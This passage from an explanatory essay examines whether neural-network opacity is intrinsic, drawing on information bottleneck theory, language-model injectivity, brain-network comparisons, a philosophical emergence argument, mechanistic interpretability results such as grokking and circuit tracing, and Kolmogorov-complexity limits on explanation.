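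Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018), in *On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, found that none of the three claims (two phases, a causal link to generalisation, and an origin in random batches) holds in general. Much depends on how one measures the information. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby used units with the tanh function, an S-shaped curve that flattens out near −1 and 1, and sorted their outputs into 30 bins. If a unit receives totals of 1 and 2 for two different inputs, tanh turns them into 0.76 and 0.96, which fall into different bins. Weights tend to grow during training, and if the totals triple to 3 and 6, tanh gives 0.995 and 0.99999, which fall into the same bin. The measured information drops although the two outputs still differ. With the same totals, a ReLU unit's outputs would move farther apart, from 1 and 2 to 3 and 6.

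Saxe and colleagues observed this pattern, according to *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020). Functions that flatten at both ends produced a compression phase, but those that flatten at one end or not at all did not. In an updated version of their paper, they reproduced the compression while training on the full set of examples at every step, which removes the randomness of the batches.

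Later experiments have not settled how common compression is. Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell (2019), in *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks*, used measures that adapt to the activations and found some compression even without flattening functions. But the amount varied widely between random starting points, and only compression in the last layer was associated with better performance on new examples. *Information Bottleneck Theory on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) reports no compression phase in standard image networks, even with tanh, and the review *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023) calls the results for networks trained on labelled examples inconsistent. These mixed results weaken the case that compression is a precondition of intelligence. A more modest finding by Saxe and colleagues seems safer. When part of the input is irrelevant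 to the task, the hidden layers compress that part, while their total information about the input may keep rising.

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that a standard language model almost surely gives different hidden states to any two different texts, so its stages need not lose any information about the text. (A hidden state is the list of activations that the model computes at one position in the text, and a function is injective if different inputs always give different outputs.) For any two different texts, the squared distance between their final hidden states is a function of the model's weights. Because the model's operations are smooth in a strict mathematical sense, this distance is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of weights that has no volume, as a curve drawn on paper has no area. Nikolaou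 and colleagues constructed weights that give the two texts different final hidden states, so the distance can't be zero for all weights. Random starting weights therefore have probability zero of falling in the set where the distance is zero. A step of gradient descent can stretch and bend the space of weights, but it can't flatten a region with volume into a set with none, so training does not lead there either.

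They also looked for exceptions by comparing the final states of 100,000 texts, about five billion pairs, in six models, and found no two the same. The smallest distances between states typically grew from the early layers to the late ones, the opposite of progressive loss, although activations also tend to get larger in later layers. They then recovered texts from hidden states. The state at each position depends only on the text up to that point, so their algorithm tries candidate tokens for the first position until the computed state matches the recorded one, keeps that token, and moves on to the next position. It recovered every token of 100 prompts, each 20 tokens long, in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. This took 28 seconds per prompt on average, compared with more than an hour when the algorithm tried tokens in random order.

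The algorithm needs the states at every position. Recovery from the final state alone is possible in principle, but Nikolaou and colleagues left an efficient method to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) similarly says that there is exactly one correct answer, but that it is hard to compute efficiently. The proof also requires smooth functions, so it does not cover ReLU networks such as the tent map, or models with weights rounded to a few bits. In the tests, however, rounding did not give any two texts the same state.

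Recovering a prompt doesn't explain the answer to it. An encrypted message preserves every letter of the original, but nobody can read it without the key. Loss of information is neither necessary nor sufficient for opacity to observers, since a language model can be opaque while preserving all of its input, and the stacked tent map is transparent even though it discards information. When a layer discards something, the later layers lose access to it, but an observer who has recorded the earlier activations still has it. If the bottleneck theory were right, it would support a claim about information hiding between the parts of a network, but linking that claim to what experts can explain would still require an argument.

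### Two meanings of "layer" in the brain

Neuroscientists use the word "layer" for two things that are easy to confuse when comparing brains with artificial networks. The first is anatomical. Most of the cerebral cortex, the folded outer part of the brain, has six thin layers that differ in the types and density of their cells. In areas that process the senses, signals from the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, arrive mainly in the fourth layer. Cells in the second and third layers send signals to other areas of cortex, those in the fifth send them to structures below the cortex, and those in the sixth send them back to the thalamus. The layers also exchange signals with one another in loops, so they are not six steps in a sequence, and their number does not measure the depth of the brain's processing.

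A network's layers correspond more closely to the sequence of areas in the visual system than to the layers of the cortex, which are stacked sheets of cells within each area. Signals from the eyes pass through the thalamus to the primary visual area, V1, and then through V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal cortex, or IT. Cells in V1 respond to simple features such as edges in a small part of the visual field, whereas many cells in IT respond to whole objects over a large part of it. Anatomists work out the order of the areas partly from the sheets, because forward connections tend to end in the fourth sheet of the next area and backward connections tend to avoid the fourth sheet.

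In *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex* (2014), Yamins, Hong and colleagues found a match between these areas and the stages of an artificial network. They optimised a network to recognise objects, without fitting it to brain recordings, and then used weighted sums of its activations to predict the responses of neurons in macaques that saw the same images. The network's top layer predicted about half of the explainable variation in IT, and an intermediate layer best predicted V4. Among the many networks they tried, those that recognised objects better also tended to predict IT better.

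The match suggests that recognising objects leads very different systems to similar intermediate representations. It is weaker evidence that brains and networks work in the same way. A weighted sum of thousands of network units can fit many patterns, and a good prediction shows that a layer contains the relevant information in an accessible form, not that the layer obtained it as the brain does. The two systems also aren't entirely independent, because the design of image networks drew on studies of the cat visual system.

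*Brain-optimized deep neural network models of human visual areas learn non-hierarchical representations* (St-Yves, Allen and colleagues, 2023) describes networks trained directly on brain scans to predict activity in V1 to V4. A network that had to predict all four areas through one shared sequence of layers developed a hierarchy. A network with a separate branch for each area did not, although it was free to, and it still predicted activity accurately. So a good match with the visual areas does not require a deep hierarchy. *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models of inferotemporal visual cortex* (Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2023) reports that the relation between accuracy and resemblance to IT has reversed. As networks became better at recognising images, they became worse at predicting the activity of IT neurons. Apparently networks can become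 good at vision in different ways, some of them less like the brain's.

Suzuki, Pennartz and Aru, in *How deep is the brain? The shallow brain hypothesis* (2023), question whether the brain is a deep hierarchy. They note that every cortical area, high or low in the hierarchy, exchanges signals directly with structures below the cortex. The primary visual cortex (V1), for instance, can influence behaviour without going through the inferotemporal cortex (IT), a higher visual area, because neurons in V1's layer 5 send signals to a part of the midbrain that helps direct the eyes. They propose that the cortical hierarchy works together with a massively parallel arrangement, missing from standard deep networks, in which many areas run their own short loops through the thalamus and other structures.

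Researchers agree on the anatomy but dispute how much of the brain's work the short loops do. Timing gives the hypothesis some support. About 150 milliseconds after a photograph appears, people's brain activity differs depending on whether it contains an animal. If each step takes around ten milliseconds, that leaves time for about fifteen steps. But slower kinds of thought have time for many more, and a loop can supply depth without a long chain of areas. Telgarsky proved that a three-unit network run repeatedly on its own output can compute the tent function with any number of passes. A brain with few stages could likewise get a lot of depth by reusing them.

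If the hypothesis is right, intelligence does not require a long chain of distinct stages, since brains manage without one. This does not make the brain easier to explain, because many loops that run at once and affect one another could be harder to follow than a single sequence. The opacity of brains therefore gives no particular support to the idea that depth makes networks opaque.

### Opacity as emergence

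In *Epistemic Opacity*, a philosophy thesis from the University of Cape Town, Schoeman (2024) makes a broader argument from brains to networks, one that does not depend on counting stages. Schoeman proposes that the opacity of networks is "a feature, not a bug". The argument concerns opacity to observers, and in it Schoeman makes no claim about consciousness or whether a self needs hidden workings.

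It begins with history. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described neurons as logical devices, and in 1958 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt presented the Perceptron, an early artificial network, as a model of the brain. Engineers later turned networks into practical tools, and many researchers came to think that the tools had grown too different from brains for comparison. Schoeman thinks that they are still similar at each of the three levels at which the neuroscientist David Marr proposed to study any system that processes information:

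- The hardware of both consists of units that pass signals along weighted connections. The weights differ from one another and can change.
- In representation and algorithm, both use patterns of activation, and the distances between patterns reflect which things tend to go together.
- The goals of the computation overlap, since both do well at tasks such as vision and language.

Schoeman claims only that networks abstract one principle of how brains work, not that they are brains or even that they model minds. The East Gate Centre in Harare similarly borrows its ventilation design from termite mounds, and it uses less than a tenth of the energy of a conventional building its size.

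According to Schoeman, this principle produces opacity because the network *fragments* a piece of information across many units. Each unit *amalgamates* its fragment with fragments of other things and *reduces* the mixture to a single number, which it sends on. Schoeman argues that by the time a recognisable pattern of activation forms, the reasoning that led to it has been lost. Following Hasson and colleagues, Schoeman adds that brains and networks have arrived at the same method of generalising from very large numbers of examples.

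The last step is to classify the result as *emergence*, which roughly means that a whole has properties that its parts lack. Schoeman draws two criteria from the philosophical literature. Scientists must find the property hard to explain satisfactorily, and there must be a *failure of aggregativity*, the philosopher William Wimsatt's term for cases where the properties of the parts do not simply add up to the property of the whole. Networks meet both criteria. If a network refuses a woman called Lucie a mortgage, the bank can tell her that the system is reliable, but it cannot explain the refusal by adding up what the artificial neurons did. Schoeman argues that since brains are full of emergent properties, we should expect a successful imitation of their processing to have some too, and to be hard to explain for the same reason.

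### Whether emergence explains the opacity

The evidence on injectivity counts against the claim that reasoning is lost along the way. A single unit does reduce many inputs to one number, but a layer has thousands of units, and in the language models that Nikolaou and colleagues tested, the layer as a whole preserved the text. Observers can also record every activation, so the intermediate steps are not lost to them either. The rest of the argument, that the information ends up scattered and mixed, is true, and superposition is one well-understood way this happens. But people can sometimes separate what a network has mixed.

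The similarities at Marr's levels do not explain opacity either. The small exclusive-or network has every similarity on the list except the wide range of abilities, yet it is easy to explain. Whatever makes large networks opaque must be something the small one lacks, such as size.

Failures of aggregativity are too common to explain opacity, as the same small network shows. Neither of its hidden units computes exclusive or, and adding up what each does alone won't reveal that the whole network does, yet we understand the network fully once we consider how the units are connected. Wimsatt observed that very few properties of systems are aggregative, so most are emergent in this sense. Schoeman accepts this and uses the other criterion, difficulty of explanation, to narrow the concept. But that difficulty is the opacity that emergence was supposed to account for, so it is circular to say that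 networks are opaque because they are emergent.

Schoeman might reply that the argument identifies a kind of difficulty that we also face with brains. The philosopher David Chalmers's distinction between weak and strong emergence would give this reply some force. A property is *weakly* emergent if it is surprising given the laws that govern the parts, and *strongly* emergent if nobody could deduce it from facts about the parts even in principle. Strong emergence would make opacity permanent. Schoeman says that networks are strongly emergent, and acknowledges that Chalmers disagrees. Chalmers has the better case, because anyone with the weights and the input can calculate what the network will do. Schoeman reaches the opposite conclusion by replacing "cannot deduce in principle" with "cannot at present explain adequately", and a better method could make that second condition false.

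Hasson and colleagues think that networks are not opaque, and that people demand human-readable rules from systems that do not contain any. Schoeman's thesis replies that a network which predicts well has found a real pattern in the world, in the philosopher Daniel Dennett's sense, and that people should in theory be able to express the same pattern in their own terms, even if translating it is difficult. Schoeman uses "bug" to mean a mistake in design, so the thesis's title amounts to the claim that opacity is a natural result of building networks in this way. Someone who holds the contingent claim can agree with that completely, and add only that researchers may find the translation or build networks in another way.

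The thesis supports the claim that opacity is intrinsic to intelligence only if any intelligent system must process information as brains and networks do. Their shared opacity is weak evidence for this, since brains inspired the design of networks. Both may also be hard to understand partly because researchers study them with similar methods. Neuroscientists who applied their usual techniques to a simple microprocessor failed to recover how it worked, although its design was fully known. A copy can also be easier to understand than its model. The East Gate Centre was modelled on termite mounds, and its architect knows how air moves through the building, even if much about termites remains unknown. Training, rather than an architect, fills in a network's details, but this suggests that opacity comes partly from how networks are built, which can change.

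Schoeman even gives an example of ability without this kind of opacity. Deep Blue II, the first computer to beat a world chess champion, could search up to 330 million positions a second, but it followed written rules, and its programmers could trace which rules had decided a move. Schoeman uses it to show that opacity does not come from scale alone. That is open to doubt, because no one could hold such a long search in mind, and this might be enough to make the program opaque by Søgaard's standard. But chess players can understand the criteria such a program uses to evaluate a position, because people wrote them. Chess was long considered a test of intelligence, so Deep Blue is evidence against the view that every ability of this sort requires the brain's way of processing information. However, it played only chess, and programs built on written rules have never come close to the range of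 today's networks.

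## Recovering the workings of a trained network

In *mechanistic interpretability*, researchers try to work out the method that a trained network uses, and they have sometimes succeeded. They usually look for circuits, which are sets of features or units whose connections carry out an identifiable step of the computation. Successes are the most direct evidence for the contingent claim, because they explain how the network works without removing any of its abilities.

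### Addition on a circle

The best-known success is with a small network that adds. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to add modulo 113. Sums wrap around at 113, as hours do at 12 on a clock, so 100 + 50 gives 150 − 113 = 37. The network trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 ordered pairs of numbers from 0 to 112. It quickly got those pairs right but failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent, a delayed jump that researchers call *grokking*. A memorised table couldn't have supplied those answers, so the network must have learned a method.

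The method treats numbers as rotations. For a whole number k, the frequency, let w = 2πk/113. The network represents the input a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), the coordinates of a point on a circle. When k is 1, each step from one number to the next is 1/113 of a turn. Turning by 100 steps and then by 50 goes once round the circle and 37 steps further, so the subtraction of 113 takes care of itself. The network finds the combined rotation by multiplying and adding coordinates:

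cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

It then scores every possible answer c:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. Because cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants for each c, this last step is an ordinary weighted sum.

With one frequency, the best wrong answer would score 0.998, almost as high as the right answer's 1. The network used five frequencies (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and added up the scores. A wrong answer that scores high at one frequency tends to score low at others. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer about 2.6.

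An early clue was that the activations rose and fell in regular waves as the inputs changed. Nanda and colleagues applied a Fourier transform, which rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves. The network represented its inputs using only six of 56 possible frequencies, and the later stages used five of those. Of the 512 hidden units, 433 closely followed a formula built from the sines and cosines of a single frequency.

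Patterns like these could be by-products of some other method, so Nanda and colleagues also altered the network. Replacing the activations of the 433 units with the formulas' values raised the loss by only 3 per cent and did not change the accuracy. The stages after the hidden units appeared to use only ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. Erasing everything outside those directions halved the loss, while erasing the ten directions made the network do worse than if it had assigned every answer equal probability. Finally, they replaced the network's output scores, more than 1.4 million of them, with the scoring formula and five fitted coefficients, which cut the already tiny loss by about four-fifths.

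So a few lines can explain a network with more than 200,000 weights, and the procedure they describe does the task slightly better than the network. By Søgaard's standard the network was opaque on inspection, and a lot of manual work removed most of that opacity. Some remains, since 79 of the hidden units fit a single frequency less well. But the conditions were unusually favourable. Mathematicians already knew the identities, the researchers could test every possible input, and the network did only one thing. Nanda and colleagues point out that larger models use more and bigger circuits, and that analysing them would require automating much of the work.

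*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same trigonometric identities in a diffusion model, a network that generates images, which had learned to add numbers given as pictures. But *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) reports that networks without attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between positions in the input, can learn modular addition without these identities. Researchers therefore have to look inside each network to learn its method, even when they know exactly what it computes.

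### Finding features in a language model

For most of what a language model does, there is no textbook formula to look for, and superposition leaves many of its units with several meanings. Researchers therefore start by searching for the directions that represent features. One tool is the *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that they train on the activations of the first. It takes in a list x of m activations from one layer of the model, passes them through a hidden layer of n units, with n much larger than m, and has to give back the same m numbers:

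f = max(0, Wx + b); x′ = Vf + d

Each number in f is the strength of one candidate feature, and the matching column of V is its arrow. Training adjusts W, V, b and d to minimise

‖x − x′‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

while keeping every arrow at length 1. The squared distance measures how badly the autoencoder rebuilds the activations. The sum penalises it for using many features or strong ones, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

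The pentagon of five features in two dimensions shows what the penalty does. Suppose the activations lie exactly at the tip of arrow 1. The autoencoder could reconstruct them perfectly from feature 1 at strength 1, or from the neighbouring features 2 and 5 at strength 1.62 each. The penalty is λ for the single feature and 3.24λ for the pair, so training favours the single feature. If the model's own features are sparse, the description with the smallest penalty has a good chance of being the right one. The objective does not include meaning, so people label each feature afterwards by reading the texts on which it is most active.

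A sparse autoencoder describes what one layer represents, but not how the model got from one layer to the next. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, uses a related tool called a *transcoder*. A transcoder takes the input to a block of units and is trained to predict the block's output, so its features stand in for the block's computation. In the paper's version, each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer's block and every later block. The sparsity penalty levels off as a feature gets stronger, so it depends mostly on how many features are active. The largest transcoder imitated Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024, and had 30 million features, of which 235 were active at each token on average.

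### Tracing one answer

Ameisen and colleagues use the transcoder to build an *attribution graph*, a map of the steps that lead from one prompt to one output. They run the model on the prompt and substitute transcoder features for the blocks of units. The substitution is imperfect, so they add correction terms, called *error nodes*, that make up the difference exactly. They also freeze the original run's attention pattern, which determines how much each position in the text draws on every other.

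With these things fixed, the input to a feature is a plain sum. Each earlier feature contributes its activation multiplied by the weight of its connection, so a feature with activation 2 and a weight of 0.5 contributes 1. Input tokens and error nodes contribute in the same way. The graph has an arrow for each contribution. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so the researchers remove the parts with little influence on the output. This typically cuts the number of features and other nodes to a tenth and reduces the behaviour explained by about a fifth. They then group features with similar meanings by hand.

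*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model answers "Austin" when asked to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. It might have memorised the connection, or it might infer that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas. The graph contained both routes. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to promote "Austin". Another path ran more directly from Dallas to Austin.

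Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph on the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected those for naming a capital, and the model then named other state capitals. Suppressing the features for naming a capital made the model complete the sentence with something other than a capital. When they replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

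The swap is the best of these tests, because many kinds of damage would stop a model from saying "Austin", but few would make it name the capital of the state the researchers had inserted. Some of the other matching results are less informative, because the way the researchers hold earlier layers fixed guarantees certain effects on features. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output.

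The method can also contradict its users' expectations. Lindsey and colleagues expected a model writing a rhyming couplet to improvise until the end of the line. Instead, features for possible rhymes such as "rabbit" and "habit" were already active before the second line began, and changing these features changed how the line ended. If the researchers were reading their own ideas into the graphs, they would probably have found improvisation.

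But these are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even in those cases they believe they captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. They found features for planned rhymes in about half of the poems they examined. For the rest, they could not tell whether the model had not planned or the transcoder had missed the features.

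### What the graphs leave out

The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7 per cent, compared with 11.5 per cent for a smaller research model with 18 layers. Error nodes represent what the transcoders fail to reconstruct. They have no interpretation and no incoming arrows, so any path traced back to one ends there. In one example, the model refused a malware request with scrambled letters. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, and Ameisen and colleagues could not trace where the refusal came from.

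Freezing attention hides another part of the computation. If a text mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after "Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally" but does not show why the model attended to that word, which is the interesting step. Older methods could show this, at least in very small models. Similarly, on a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter beside 1945 but does not show how the model determined that 1945 was right.

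The features a transcoder finds depend on how many the researchers set it to find. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that the model completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them. They found only narrower features that each covered some of the prompts, and features became narrower still as the transcoder grew. A specific feature can also take over cases from a general one, leaving, for example, a feature for American cities other than New York and Los Angeles. Adding features reduces the reconstruction error, so the most complete description doesn't have the most useful concepts. Ameisen and colleagues think a transcoder that arranges features in a hierarchy, from broad to narrow, might help. If no transcoder size is right, however, the features may be partly a product of the tool.

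A transcoder could also copy a model's activations perfectly but compute them differently. One of the team's graphs, made with a separate transcoder for each layer, contained features for Copenhagen and Denmark that reinforced one another over several layers. The cross-layer transcoder compressed these repeated steps into one, which is easier to read but misrepresents the mechanism if the model really repeats them. To measure the problem, the researchers made the same change in the model and in its substitute and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably from layer to layer.

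Labels are another source of error. The researchers could run the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100 and see exactly when each feature was active. This showed that several labels they had chosen by reading example texts were wrong. One feature they had labelled "the sum ends in 5" detected a number ending in 6 added to a number ending in 9. Most topics can't be checked exhaustively like this, so some labels in other graphs are probably wrong too.

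### Many explanations that pass the test

Tests like those described so far may also accept more than one explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) examined this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using a network small enough to search exhaustively. It had two hidden layers of three units each and computed exclusive or.

A network can compute exclusive or in several ways. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check whether the first input is 1 without the second, or the second without the first. These methods always give the same answer but use different intermediate steps, so they are different explanations of what a network does.

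Méloux and colleagues deleted parts of the network and ran what was left. They found 85 circuits that still computed exclusive or without error. For each circuit, they looked for ways to read every unit as a logic gate. An average of about 536 readings per circuit fitted the activations, giving more than 45,000 explanations in total. They also started with two algorithms and looked for units that might carry out the intermediate steps. To test a match, they copied those units' activations from a run on one input into a run on another, and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms passed perfectly, with 159 ways of matching them to the network.

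Larger networks allowed more explanations. As the hidden layers widened from two units to five, the median number of explanations found by starting with circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number, though the decline stopped being significant beyond four functions. Méloux and colleagues also trained a bigger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone.

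Part of the result is probably due to exclusive or having only four possible inputs, which leaves few cases on which an explanation could fail. Redundancy probably contributes too. If a network does the same calculation twice, each copy will pass as a complete circuit, although the correct explanation includes both. Running a circuit alone shows that it is sufficient for the answer, but the intact network may not rely on it. Nanda and colleagues removed the supposed mechanism and, in separate tests, everything else, and their account covered most of the network's units. Méloux and colleagues similarly suggest requiring an explanation to account for every part of the network or justify leaving a part out. They doubt that preferring the simplest circuit would be enough.

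They also raise the possibility that an explanation doesn't need to be unique. Lagrange's and Hamilton's formulations of classical mechanics describe the world differently but make the same predictions, and few people would call mechanics opaque for that reason. An engineer who wants to predict or control a network can likewise use any explanation that works. But if two incompatible explanations pass every test, researchers can't claim to know that either is faithful to the network. The result is therefore stronger evidence that current standards of proof are inadequate than that networks can't be explained.

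### Where the field stands

Some of the people who build these tools also doubt them. In 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that sparse autoencoders did worse than linear probes at detecting harmful requests unlike those in the training examples. A linear probe is a weighted sum of activations, fitted to labelled examples. The team gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority, and later moved away from complete reverse engineering towards narrower questions with a practical test. A probe can detect that a model represents harm without explaining how the model uses that information. Still, if an autoencoder had found the model's own concept of harm, its features should have worked about as well as the probe.

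Others have continued with circuit tracing. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announces a public version of the method for models whose weights anyone can download, and describes the graphs it produces as partly revealing a model's steps. Neuronpedia, a website that hosts the graphs, has published replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The results therefore don't depend on a single laboratory, although researchers who use the same method will all miss whatever it fails to detect.

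Some 2026 work borrows from neuroscience. In *The Connectome of a Large Language Model*, Deng and Jin examined whether brains and language models have a similar organisation. They took 16,384 transcoder features from each layer of two small Gemma models, recorded which were active together over a million tokens, and analysed the resulting networks with standard tools for studying brains. A map of which features are active together does not by itself explain what the model computes. The most complete explanations published in 2026 are still of small networks that do arithmetic, while explanations of language models remain partial, each covering one prompt or one kind of behaviour.

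### What a failed analysis shows

The microprocessor study mentioned earlier shows why this patchy record doesn't imply that large networks have no workings people could understand. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied the usual methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, a chip used in early home computers. Engineers understand it completely, from its 3,510 main transistors to the way it carries out instructions. A simulation gave Jonas and Kording the state of every transistor and wire at every moment, far more than anyone can record from a brain. They treated the start-up of three video games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's behaviour.

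"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" tested neuroscience methods on a simulated chip running three video games. It disabled the transistors one at a time, much as neuroscientists study the effects of brain damage. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and 186 others were each necessary for only one game. Those 186 belong to general-purpose parts such as adders, and none specialises in a game, although the result could be misread as evidence of a *Donkey Kong* transistor. The activity of some transistors also varied strongly with the brightness of the latest pixel, although they had no direct role in setting it.

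Jonas and Kording then compressed the activity of all the transistors into six underlying signals. Some of these matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory, but the matches explained little about how the chip processes information. None of the methods led to the description that engineering students learn, in which the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it, and sends numbers to a unit that adds them.

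So an analysis may fail because of the tools, even when the researchers have perfect data. The study is just as much a problem for reported successes. The label "Dallas" on a group of features could be as misleading as the label "*Donkey Kong* transistor" if the only evidence were that the model gets the answer wrong without those features. The California swap is stronger evidence because it tests what the features represent as well as whether the model needs them.

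One objection to the comparison with a chip is that people designed the chip out of registers, adders and other named parts, so there was always an explanation in human terms to find. Nobody designed the workings of a trained network, which is why Neuronpedia's researchers compare it to a living organism. Stanford's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* makes a similar point about brains, which may lack a chip's tidy hierarchy of modules. Jonas and Kording themselves advise caution in generalising from processors to brains, but they see little reason to expect methods that failed on a simple chip to do better on a brain.

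The reply is sound. The chip study shows that failing to find an explanation is poor evidence that none exists, but it can't show that one exists for a network. The best evidence that one does is a trained network that researchers couldn't explain until they found the right tool, and *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) describes such a case. Transformers can learn to multiply modulo a prime as well as to add. When researchers looked for waves in the multiplying networks, as Nanda and colleagues had done with addition, they found every frequency at once. This suggested that the networks multiplied by a different method that was harder to understand.

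The mess came from the choice of waves. Modulo 7, the powers of 3 from 3⁰ to 3⁵ are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, and then they repeat. Since 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, adding the exponents gives their product as 3⁵, which is 5. Multiplying directly gives 12, which is also 5 modulo 7. The exponent is the number's *discrete logarithm*, and the network was using it to convert multiplication into addition on a circle. When researchers put the numbers in order of their exponents and looked for waves again, only a few frequencies remained and the units fell into clear groups.

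Nobody designed that network, yet someone with the right mathematics could have understood it all along. A trained network can therefore seem opaque even though it has an order that people can follow. The result is weaker evidence about language models, because modular multiplication has a short exact rule, and a network that gets every answer right must compute something equivalent to it. A network that classifies jokes as funny or unfunny may not contain such a rule.

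## How short a faithful explanation can be

A few lines of trigonometry were enough to explain the network that learned addition. The mathematician John von Neumann suspected that some abilities have no such short description. In a 1948 lecture he discussed McCulloch and Pitts's result that a network of idealised neurons can do anything that people can describe completely and unambiguously in words, and asked whether everything a brain does can be described that way. A triangle is easy to define, but people also recognise triangles that are crooked, half drawn or only suggested by shading, and a list of everything that counts seems endless. He thought the simplest definition of visual likeness might be the wiring of the visual brain itself.

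If he was right, better tools would not help, because the list of connections would already be the shortest description. Even an expert who knew every connection could not give a shorter one.

### Shortest descriptions

The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string of 0s and 1s is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it. A million alternating 0s and 1s have a low complexity, because a one-line loop prints them. The first million binary digits of π look random, but they also have a low complexity, because a short program can compute them. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because no program much shorter than the record can print it. Changing the programming language alters these figures by no more than a fixed amount, the length of a program that translates one language into the other.

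A count proves that most long strings are like the coin tosses. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits, but at most 2^(k+1) − 1 programs of k bits or fewer, and each program prints at most one string. So fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than the string. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, applies the same count to functions. A function that gives a yes-or-no answer to 20 yes-or-no inputs amounts to a table of 1,048,576 answers, and nearly all such functions have no program much shorter than the table.

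Approximate descriptions of a random function are also long, though not as long as Rao claims. His proof shows that an explanation up to about 18 per cent of the table's length will be wrong for at least a quarter of the inputs. He claims the same for any explanation even slightly shorter than the table, but a program could store three-quarters of the table and, for the remaining inputs, give whichever of the two answers is more common among them. It would be wrong for at most an eighth of all inputs.

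A network that does well on new examples cannot have learned a random function. A random function's answers to half the inputs give no information about its answers to the other half, so no training method could do better than guessing. The network must have found some regularity, which means its function can be described more briefly than by listing the answer to every input. That description may still be far too long for a person to understand, and even a short one may explain nothing.

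DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. Its weights follow from the rules of chess, the training program and a supply of random numbers, which a short formula can generate. A program of modest length could therefore reproduce all the weights by repeating the training, provided that it did the arithmetic in the same order. The weights therefore have low Kolmogorov complexity, but nobody could learn from that program why AlphaZero gave up a bishop. A telephone directory has high Kolmogorov complexity but is easy to understand, because each answer depends on a single line. Von Neumann's conjecture is most worrying for abilities, perhaps including face recognition, that need a long description and use much of it for every answer.

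### Accuracy against length

Rao defines an explanation of a function f as another function that approximates f and has a short enough program. He proves that a perfect explanation is at least as long as the shortest program for f. This follows because any program that always gives the same outputs as f is itself a program for f. Rao infers that no perfect explanation of a model can be simpler than the model. This is true only if "the model" means the function and not the network that computes it. The addition network has many weights, but its function can be written in one line.

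The definition doesn't require an explanation to describe the network's mechanism, so an explanation could match every output even if the network works quite differently. The minimum length still applies to complete, faithful explanations, because a complete account of the mechanism is enough to calculate every output.

How much this matters depends on how much error people will accept. The theorem guarantees only that a shorter explanation fails for at least one input, and a description of face recognition that failed for one photograph in a billion would be a major success. Rao therefore asks how an explanation's length trades off against its error for functions whose output changes gradually with the input. A rough explanation of such a function could divide the range of each input into ten parts and list one output for each combination. Two inputs give 100 combinations, and ten inputs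 give ten billion. An image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 inputs, so the list would need 10⁷⁸⁴ entries.

Rao concludes that the length of explanations grows exponentially with the number of inputs. But a list is only one form of explanation, and usually a bad one. For example, one line exactly describes the average brightness of 784 pixels, which changes gradually with each pixel. This also contradicts Rao's theorem giving a minimum error for all functions that change gradually with their inputs. Another count would show that some of these functions do need enormous descriptions, but we can't tell from mathematics alone whether the functions that networks learn are among them. Rao also concludes that no regulation can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations people understand and negligible error. That follows only if those capabilities require functions with no short approximation,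 which is the point in dispute.

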